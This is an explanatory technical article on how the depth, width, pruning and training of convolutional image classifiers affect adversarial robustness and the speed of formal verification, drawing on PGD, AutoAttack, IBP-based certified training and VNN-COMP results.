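# How network architecture affects certified robustness and adversarial training of image classifiers

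## The parts of a convolutional network and two measures of robustness

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using labelled examples. A very slight change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make such a network output a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A classifier is robust on a picture if it labels the picture correctly and no change within an agreed limit alters that label.

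Researchers measure robustness in two ways. They attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly, or they try to prove that no attack can succeed and count the images for which they find a proof. The network's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they are connected, affects both counts, though not always in the same direction.

### A small network, part by part

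A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers in three grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across the picture. At every position, the layer multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products over all channels to get one output number (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). The outputs form a new grid, called a feature map. A layer usually has many kernels, each producing its own feature map, and these maps are the input channels of the next layer.

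A rectified linear unit (ReLU) follows most convolutions. It outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). Without ReLUs or another nonlinear function between them, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear function.

Suppose a network has three convolutions, all with 3 by 3 kernels. The second has a stride of two, so its kernel moves two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width of the maps. The network then averages each of the 32 final maps to one number, and a linear layer turns these averages into ten scores, one per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

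| Layer | Output | Weights | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 16 maps of 32×32 | 432 | 442,368 |
| Convolution 2, stride 2 | 32 maps of 16×16 | 4,608 | 1,179,648 |
| Convolution 3 | 32 maps of 16×16 | 9,216 | 2,359,296 |
| Final linear layer | 10 scores | 320 | 320 |

Depth is the number of layers, or larger blocks, the network applies in sequence. Here it is four, counting every layer with weights. Width is the number of channels in a layer, or neurons in a linear layer. The three convolutions have widths of 16, 32 and 32. A stage is a group of layers or blocks that work at the same resolution, so the first convolution is one stage and the other two form a second.

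A network's parameter count, the total number of weights, depends on both its width and its depth. A convolution has one weight for each combination of input channel, output channel and kernel position, so the third layer has 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 weights. Doubling the width everywhere doubles both the input and output channels in the middle layers, and the total rises from 14,576 to 56,800, nearly fourfold. Four or five extra layers of 32 channels would add about as many weights without changing the width. An experiment that compares a "large" network with a "small" one therefore shows little about the effect of width or depth unless it holds the other fixed.

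Nor does the parameter count settle the amount of computation, which researchers give in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations needed for one forward pass. The 432 weights of the first layer each do their work at 1,024 positions, the 9,216 weights of the third at only 256. If the second layer moved its kernel one pixel at a time, the network would still have 14,576 weights, but it would need 14.6 million multiplications where it now needs 4.0 million. (Counting the additions as well roughly doubles such figures, and authors differ on whether they do.)

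Padding consists of values, usually zeros, that a layer adds around its input before the convolution. For an input of size i, a kernel of size k, a stride s and p rows of padding on each side, Dumoulin and Visin give the output size as (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, with the fraction rounded down. One row of zeros keeps the small network's maps at 32, 16 and 16 pixels a side. Without padding they would shrink to 30, 14 and 12. Where the kernel overlaps the border, it covers padding zeros as well as real values. At a corner, a 3×3 kernel covers four real values and five zeros. Border positions make up 124 of the 1,024 in a 32×32 map and 60 of the 256 in a 16×16 map, so their share grows as the maps get smaller.

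A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, and a block with a skip connection is called a residual block. With a skip connection around the third convolution, the layer would receive 32 maps x and compute 32 new maps F(x), and the network would pass on x + F(x). The addition needs no weights. Around the second convolution, the input and output shapes differ, so designers usually put a small convolution on the skip path to make them match. If all the weights in F are zero, a residual block outputs its input unchanged, whereas a plain convolution with zero weights discards it.

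Two larger designs recur in the experiments. One is the wide residual network (WRN). WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the channels of the basic version. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) widened a residual network by the same factor, to filter counts of 16, 160, 320 and 640. The other design is CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers and more than 10 million parameters. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for training provably robust networks, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) describe CNN7 as having a ReLU after every layer except the last, with batch normalisation before each ReLU. Batch normalisation rescales each channel by its mean and spread over a batch of images.

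### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may change. The usual threat model assumes the attacker knows everything about the network. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes this "white-box" attacker as having the full architecture and all the weights. The attacker may raise or lower each number in the picture by at most ε, the perturbation radius, independently of the others. This is a bound in the ℓ∞ norm. On a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, a radius of 8/255 means eight of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file. The permitted pictures form a box around the original, with 3,072 dimensions for the small network above. The radius must be limited because, as Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture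 uniformly grey.

Training needs a single number to reduce, the loss. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the pictures as they are. For robust training Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the objective. With θ for the weights, x for a picture, y for its label and δ for the change, the task is to

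choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : every |δᵢ| ≤ ε }.

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the highest loss anywhere in the box. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size in reasonable time. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, write down the two substitutes and their order:

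loss at the attack's picture ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a verifier's bounds.

The left half holds because an attack produces one picture inside the box, and a maximum cannot be smaller than any single value. The right half holds because a verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, computes limits on the network's scores that are guaranteed to cover every picture in the box, so the worst case they allow is at least as bad as the real one. The limits usually also cover scores that no picture in the box produces. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example of a small network in which the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one, so the network is robust. A simple verifier can prove only that the wrong class scores at most 0.6 above the right one, which is not enough to prove robustness.

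### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack. It starts from a random point in the box and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. It then moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss, puts any pixel that has left the box back on the edge, and repeats. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, and more steps make the attack stronger. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 87.3% of unmodified test pictures correctly. Under PGD at a radius of 8/255, it classified 50.0% correctly after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty, although its true robustness was the same in both tests.

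Weak attacks have made many defences look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and part to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even if a small change to the image would produce a wrong answer. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack called FAB that searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had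 reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

Suppose a network correctly labels 90 of 100 unaltered test pictures, so its clean accuracy is 90%. PGD finds adversarial examples for 25 of those 90, and AutoAttack finds them for five more. Robust accuracy is then 65% under PGD and 60% under AutoAttack. A verifier proves that 40 of the remaining 60 pictures are safe against every change within the radius, so certified accuracy is 40%. The other 20 have neither a successful attack nor a proof, so true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. A better attack would lower the upper bound, and a better verifier, or more time for the same one, would raise the lower bound.

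Suppose next that a change in architecture raises certified accuracy to 48% and lowers robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 57%. The network has become easier to prove robust, but its true robust accuracy may have risen, for example from 41% to 56%, or fallen, for example from 59% to 49%. We could conclude that the network had become more robust only if its new certified accuracy exceeded its old robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

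### Training against attacks and training with bounds

Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training uses the lower bound. For each batch of pictures, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, replaces the pictures with the perturbed versions, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those. With seven PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eight forward and backward passes, where ordinary training takes one. A theorem by Danskin shows that this procedure moves the weights in a useful direction if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for ReLU networks, so the evidence for the method is empirical. The loss on attacked pictures falls steadily during training, and the trained networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove in a practical amount of time that the networks are robust.

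Certified training uses the upper bound. Its basic form relies on interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. The trainer computes the loss from the worst scores that the final limits allow and adjusts the weights to reduce it. These limits can be very loose for an ordinary network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that training on them, with a suitable loss and schedule, makes the network adapt until they are tight. The radius typically starts at zero and increases gradually to the target, because the full radius makes early training unstable. Training on these limits lowers clean accuracy, since the loss penalises the network for many outcomes that could never occur.

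Newer methods mix the two bounds. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced, applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole one. It first runs PGD to find a damaging image, then draws a box of radius λε around it, with λ between 0 and 1, and shifts this box inwards if it extends beyond the whole one. For example, with a radius of 8 brightness steps and λ = 0.25, if the attack has raised a pixel by 8, SABR considers changes of 4 to 8 from the pixel's original value, while plain IBP considers changes of −8 to 8. SABR is the same as IBP training at λ = 1 and approaches adversarial training as λ approaches 0.

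MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, computes a weighted sum of both losses: (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss. The best α can be very small because the IBP loss can be much larger than the attack loss. If the attack loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is 20, an α of 0.02 makes the IBP term nearly half of the sum. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues searched α values from 0.01 to 0.05 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 0.4 to 0.6 at 8/255.

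Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a separate verifier computes them after training, and its proofs don't depend on how the network was trained.

### The usual test beds

Most experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images, and certified training on it usually uses a radius of only 1/255. The percentages below come from Mao and colleagues, who trained the same CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with four methods.

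| Training | Radius | Clean | Robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

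The zeros mean that the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten pictures within its limit of 1,000 seconds each, not that the PGD-trained networks are fragile. For the IBP network at 2/255, the two measures differ by 0.11 points, so its true robustness is known almost exactly. The robust figures come from AutoAttack for the PGD-trained networks and from PGD plus a search by the verifier for the others. Mao and colleagues judge these two procedures to be of similar strength. At 8/255, a later variant of adversarial training called EDAC did better than PGD, reaching 42.48% robust accuracy on the same architecture.

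A one-point advantage for a new architecture may come only from better-chosen training settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched training settings more thoroughly and, without changing the CNN7 architecture, raised SABR's clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by more than a point each over the best earlier results. They also point out that researchers in this field commonly choose settings on the test images. In their own experiments, every method did worse when they chose settings on separate images.

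## What makes a network hard to verify

Certified accuracy depends partly on a network's verifiability, which is how easily a verifier can determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius of an image. Even if a network is robust, every verifier may fail to prove it within the time limit.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) describe an extreme case in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They adversarially trained a small network on MNIST and gave a verifier up to an hour per picture to check it at a radius of 0.1. The verifier proved only 19 of the first 100 pictures robust and took about 50 minutes per picture on average. After they changed the training to make verification easier, the verifier proved 94% of the test pictures robust in about half a second each.

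### Complete and incomplete verifiers

An incomplete verifier computes bounds on the network's scores and gives no answer if the bounds are too loose for a proof. IBP is the simplest example. A complete verifier runs until it finds either a proof or an adversarial example. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of the PyRAT verifier define completeness as always reaching a true or false result given enough time. Every verifier has a time limit, so complete verifiers also leave some pictures undecided.

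VNN-COMP is an annual contest that runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SuperSimple, which only ran an attack and computed bounds, and for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which also divided hard problems into smaller ones. On convolutional networks that classify malware, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121, so dividing problems gained almost nothing. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN 139.

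Complete verification can take very long because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. Anyone can check a proposed adversarial example quickly by running the network on it, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the size of the network. For one of the competition's benchmarks, Edoardo Manino translated logical formulas into ReLU networks so that a violating input exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists for an arbitrary formula is NP-complete. The translation needs only one hidden layer, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify.

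However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Four of the 2026 verifiers solved all 100 of Manino's problems, which had up to 100 logical variables. How hard a trained image classifier is to verify depends mostly on its ReLUs.

### One unstable ReLU

Suppose a verifier has shown that the input x of some ReLU lies between l and u for every picture in the box. If l is at least zero, the ReLU always outputs x. If u is at most zero, it always outputs zero. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and the verifier can replace it with a linear function without losing precision. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable and outputs zero for some inputs and x for others.

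On a graph, the output of an unstable ReLU runs along the horizontal axis from x = l to x = 0 and then climbs to the point (u, u). Linear programming, the standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can't represent this bend exactly. The triangle relaxation therefore allows every point in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it, with y for the output:

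y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The last of these is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). Its error is largest at x = 0, where the true output is zero and the line's value is −ul/(u − l). To the left of zero the line is lower, and to the right the true output rises faster than the line. The largest error is 0.5 for l = −1 and u = 1, but 0.095 for l = −0.1 and u = 1.9, an interval of the same width. For a given width, this error is greatest when zero is in the middle of the interval, when it equals a quarter of the width.

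Several such errors together can spoil a proof. Let x range from −1 to 1, and suppose that the correct class leads its rival by

0.3 + x + 2·ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

The true lead never falls below 0.3, so the network is robust. At x = 0, however, the relaxation allows ReLU(x) to be 0.5 while ReLU(−x) is zero. The lead then appears to be −0.2, so the verifier cannot prove that the network is robust.

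The same function can also be written in forms that are easier or harder to verify. If x always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(x) is stable and equals x. The expression ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x) + 2 also equals x, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. A tool called ReluSplitter turns a network into an equivalent one with more unstable ReLUs, which is equally robust but harder to verify. The 2026 competition used 120 problems consisting of original networks and their destabilised versions. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all of them, 96 by proof, whereas SuperSimple proved only 28.

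### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers handle unstable ReLUs by splitting the problem into cases. In the example above, the verifier can check x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. In the first case, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is zero, so the lead is 0.3. In the second, the lead is 0.3 − x, which is at least 0.3. Neither case contains an unstable ReLU, and the lead is positive in both, which proves robustness.

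*T4V* (Lin, Ivanov and colleagues) describes the general procedure, called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds for every ReLU, relaxes the unstable ones and solves the resulting linear program. If the solution contains no wrong label, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier runs the network on the input from that solution. If the network mislabels it, the input is an adversarial example. If not, the relaxation was too loose, so the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits it into its two cases and repeats the procedure on each.

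A network with k unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2^k cases, which is 1,024 for ten ReLUs, more than a million for twenty and about 10^30 for a hundred. The actual number is usually far smaller. Some combinations are impossible, as in the example, where x and −x cannot both be positive. The verifier also closes a case as soon as the bounds are good enough for a proof, even if many ReLUs in it are still unstable. Good bounds therefore save time both by leaving fewer ReLUs unstable at the start and by closing cases earlier.

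### How depth and width enter

A convolutional layer has one ReLU for every channel and position. The three-convolution network described earlier has 16,384 ReLUs in its first layer and 8,192 in each of the next two, for a total of 32,768. Doubling the width of every layer doubles this total and nearly quadruples the number of weights. Another layer of 32 channels at the lower resolution would add 8,192 ReLUs. Padding and stride also change the count, and a stride of one in the second layer would raise the total to 81,920.

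Extra layers and channels can also loosen the bounds. The error from relaxing a ReLU widens the input ranges of the ReLUs in the next layer. Wider ranges are more likely to include zero, which makes more ReLUs unstable, and they also enlarge the triangles of the unstable ones. Each neuron adds up the errors of all the neurons that feed into it, so a wider layer can pass on more error unless its weights are smaller. The verifier then treats some ReLUs as unstable even though their inputs keep the same sign for every image in the box.

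Xiao and colleagues measured this effect on their MNIST networks. Compared with the bounds an exact verifier computes, their improved interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by less than 0.4% in the first two layers. In the third layer, the overestimate reached 36.8%, and with plain interval arithmetic it was 128.5%.

The number of unstable ReLUs matters more than the total number, because the verifier never has to split a stable one. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 100 unstable ReLUs out of 1,000 to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. A large network can therefore be easy to verify if training leaves most of its ReLUs stable.

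### The same layers with different training

Xiao and colleagues trained for stability directly. For each ReLU they added the following term to the training loss:

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative when the ReLU is unstable and positive when both bounds have the same sign. The term is close to 1 for a badly unstable ReLU (0.995 when l = −2 and u = 2) and close to −1 for a clearly stable one (−0.999 when l = 1 and u = 3). Because the term is smooth, ordinary gradient training can reduce it, which would be impossible with a count of unstable ReLUs.

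They first tried simpler measures, including ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them towards zero. They then removed small weights and some of the ReLUs. The table shows results for MNIST at a radius of 0.1, with each row adding one measure to those above it.

| Training | Proved robust | Average time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
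| + ℓ1 regularisation | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + removal of small weights | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + removal of some ReLUs | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + stability term | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The time limit was an hour in the first row and two minutes in the others. Clean accuracy fell only slightly over the first four rows, from 99.17% to 98.94%. The stability term made verification 13 times as fast, but most of the increase in pictures proved robust had already come from ℓ1 regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the same approach gave 45.93% certified accuracy at 2/255, taking 13.5 seconds per picture, and 20.27% at 8/255, taking 22.3 seconds. These were early results for complete verifiers on this dataset, and certified training has since done much better.

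A comparison on a larger network separates the effects of training and architecture more cleanly. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in two ways and ran a verifier on the first 200 test pictures at 2/255, with a limit of 300 seconds each. The network has about 76,000 ReLUs, judging from its layer sizes. After adversarial training, its robust accuracy was 68.6%, but the verifier proved only 1.5% of the pictures robust and took 279 seconds on average. After certified training, the verifier proved 43.0% robust and took 6.7 seconds on average, which is about 40 times as fast. However, clean accuracy was only 54.1% after certified training, compared with 82.4% after adversarial training.

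The CORA benchmark, part of the 2026 competition, also holds the architecture fixed. Each network has seven layers of 250 neurons, for a total of 1,750 ReLUs. The proposers trained this design on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each dataset they used ordinary training, IBP training and set-based training, another method meant to ease verification. Networks trained on the same dataset therefore differ only in their weights.

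The competition tested 180 combinations of network and picture, with about 30 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 127, proved 25 safe and left 28 undecided. SuperSimple, which never splits a ReLU, proved 21 safe. Ladner and colleagues pool the three training methods in these totals, so readers can't tell from them how much each method helped. The results still show that one architecture can produce problems that are easy to prove, easy to refute or too hard for the best verifier in the time allowed.

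Lin and colleagues propose a general recipe for such training. They combine the ordinary loss L₀ with a second loss Lᵥ that rewards easy verification:

L = αL₀ + (1 − α)Lᵥ, with α between 0 and 1.

Lin and colleagues use a term, Lᵥ, that penalises negative weights, so that most weights in a layer end up with the same sign. This helps interval arithmetic give tighter bounds. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2. Their sum does range from −2 to 2, so the interval for the sum is exact. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues found that verifiability improved considerably with small losses in accuracy and robustness, up to a point beyond which the losses became prohibitive. The method changes the weights and leaves the layers as they are, although the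 subtitle of *T4V* refers to architectures.

### Removing neurons and removing weights

Pruning changes the architecture by removing parts of a network that contribute little. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compared two kinds of pruning on small fully connected networks. Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero but keeps the neurons, while neuron pruning removes whole neurons and their connections, which makes the layers narrower. The table gives their results for a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, trained on MNIST, at a radius of 0.1. The two verifiers, ERAN and Marabou, each had ten minutes per problem, and a problem counts as solved if the answer was either a proof or an adversarial example.

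| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Solved by ERAN | Solved by Marabou | Time for incomplete ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 19 | 2.12 s |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 14 of 20 | 8 of 19 | 0.23 s |
| 75% of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 19 | 0.40 s |

The network with 27 neurons was easier for both complete verifiers, even though it had nearly twice as many weights as the other pruned network. Guidotti and colleagues attribute this to the way complete verifiers encode a network, in which each ReLU adds its own variables and constraints, while removing a weight only saves some arithmetic. The incomplete version of ERAN, which does little besides arithmetic, ran faster on the network with fewer weights.

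Their second network had the same depth and twice the width. They removed half of the neurons from each network, which left 55 in the narrower one and 111 in the wider one. ERAN solved 17 of 20 problems on the narrower network and one of 20 on the wider one. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with pictures of clothing, it solved all 20 on the narrower network and none on the wider one. The narrower network was only 0.9 percentage points less accurate on clean MNIST images, at 97.5% compared with 98.4%. These networks had no robust training and the verifiers are from 2020, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size today.

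The large gain from ℓ1 regularisation in Xiao and colleagues' experiment is consistent with the finding that neurons matter more than weights. Smaller and fewer weights tighten the bounds, since a neuron with fewer inputs collects less error, and tighter bounds leave fewer ReLUs unstable. Li and colleagues make this argument for pruning in general. In their adversarially trained networks, the share of unstable ReLUs fell as they removed more weights.

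Pruning reduced verification time most where verification had been slowest. When Li and colleagues removed 65% of the channels from their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average time fell from 279 to 73 seconds and certified accuracy rose from 1.5% to 26.0%. Robust accuracy fell from 68.6% to 49.6%, and clean accuracy from 82.4% to 56.9%. The narrower network was much easier to verify but probably less robust. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and expressiveness, because a network whose ReLUs are all stable is a linear function within the box.

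With certified training, removing 21% of the channels raised clean accuracy from 54.1% to 59.2% and certified accuracy from 43.0% to 47.5%, but reduced verification time only from 6.7 to 5.7 seconds. Most ReLUs in such a network are probably already stable, so pruning has less room to speed up verification. The accuracy gains deserve some caution because Li and colleagues verified the network after every round of pruning and reported the round with the highest certified accuracy, on only 200 images. Their unpruned network was also weak by the standards of certified training, since plain IBP on CNN7 reaches about 56% at the same radius.

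### Convolutional and residual networks in the 2026 competition

Complete verifiers now handle much larger networks than those of Guidotti and colleagues. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on image classifiers in the 2026 competition, as reported by Ladner and colleagues. The time limits are averages per problem.

| Benchmark and network | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
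| MalBeWare, convolutional | 0.1–1.5 million | 100 s | 121 | 29 | 150 of 150 |
| MetaRoom, 4 or 6 layers | 0.5–7.4 million | 210 s | 93 | 6 | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100, residual, 17 or 19 convolutions | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, residual, 17 convolutions | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, convolutional | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 18 of 18 |
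| CNN7, standard and wide | over 10 million | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 38 of 60 |

The largest network, VGG-16, has a perfect score, while the much smaller CNN7 has the lowest. The main reason is the choice of problems. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, so few ReLUs can become unstable. In MetaRoom, the changes correspond to camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The two residual benchmarks leave out pictures that a simple incomplete verifier could prove. For CNN7, Konstantin Kaulen chose hard cases: 36 of the 60 had taken α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds or remained unsolved after 1,000. The solved shares therefore can't rank the architectures, but they do show that residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutions and a few million parameters can be verified on many individual pictures.

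The most direct recent evidence on how width affects verification time comes from tests Kaulen ran before choosing the CNN7 problems. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The networks were all trained with MTL-IBP and form three pairs, each with a standard CNN7 and a wider one.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided |
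|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wider network had more than twice as many undecided images. At 1,000 seconds each, these alone took over 16 days of computing, compared with less than eight for the standard network. The number rose by 70% on TinyImageNet and did not rise at 8/255. A likely reason it didn't rise at 8/255 is that the IBP loss usually has far more weight in training there, which would keep most ReLUs stable at either width. The benchmark's description doesn't list the training settings, which may have differed between the two widths, so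 width may not account for the whole difference.

The wide network's certified accuracy at 2/255 is almost six points lower than the standard network's. But because so many images are undecided, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network, so either network could be more robust.

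## Why depth and width loosen interval bounds

IBP gives looser bounds than the other common verifiers, yet *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues note that training with tighter bounds gives worse results, which earlier work attributed to harder optimisation problems. They also worked out how the looseness of IBP depends on width and depth in networks with random weights.

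### Intervals through a layer

IBP stores a centre and a radius for every neuron. A neuron whose value lies between 1 and 5 has centre 3 and radius 2. A linear layer, such as a convolution, with weights W and biases b changes the centres μ and radii r as follows:

μ becomes Wμ + b, and r becomes |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because the worst case puts each input at whichever end of its interval moves the neuron furthest, so a weight of −2 widens the range as much as a weight of 2. A ReLU acts on the two ends of the interval separately and turns −1 to 5 into 0 to 5. Gowal and colleagues put the total cost at about two forward passes.

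After one linear layer and its ReLUs, the range that IBP computes for each neuron is exact. The errors begin in the next layer, because IBP treats the neurons as independent and so allows combinations of values that no image produces.

Suppose pixel x₁ lies between 3 and 5 and pixel x₂ between 0 and 2. The first layer computes their sum and difference, and the second layer does the same with the results:

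h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, then y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂.

| Neuron | True range | IBP range |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| h₂ | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| y₁ | 6 to 10 | 4 to 12 |
| y₂ | 0 to 4 | −2 to 6 |

The two x₂ terms in y₁ cancel, leaving 2x₁. IBP gets an upper bound of 12 by combining h₁ = 7, which requires x₂ = 2, with h₂ = 5, which requires x₂ = 0. Since h₁ and h₂ are always positive here, ReLUs between the layers would change nothing, so IBP can lose precision even if every ReLU is stable.

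If y₁ is the score of the correct class and y₂ that of its rival, IBP's ranges allow a lead as low as 4 − 6 = −2, so the proof fails. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last layer with the subtraction of the scores. The lead y₁ − y₂ equals 2h₂, and h₂ is at least 1, so the lead is at least 2, its true minimum. Merging removes only the last layer's error, and in a deeper network the ranges of h₁ and h₂ would already contain errors from earlier layers.

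### Tightness and the condition for exact bounds

Mao and colleagues developed their theory for deep linear networks, which have several linear layers and no ReLUs. Such a network computes a single linear function, but IBP still handles it layer by layer. With two weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and ε as a vector holding the radius of every pixel, the output radii are

|W₂W₁|ε for the smallest correct box, and |W₂||W₁|ε for the IBP box.

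The first formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. The second takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. In the example, W₂W₁ has 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the true radius is 2. |W₂||W₁| has 2 in every entry, which gives a radius of 4.

Tightness is the true radius divided by IBP's radius, which is 0.5 in this example. If tightness is 1 for the correct class's margins over its rivals, IBP alone correctly decides whether the network is robust on an image. If it is close to 0, almost all of IBP's radius is error. The error compounds as layers are added. Stacking three copies of the example's pair of layers multiplies the true radius by 8 and IBP's radius by 64, so tightness falls to 1/8.

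The two formulas agree for every input box, making IBP exact, if and only if no input reaches any output along two paths with weights of opposite sign. Each hidden neuron provides a path from every input to every output, and a path's weight is the product of the two weights along it. The example violates this condition because x₂ reaches y₁ through h₁ with weight 1 and through h₂ with weight −1.

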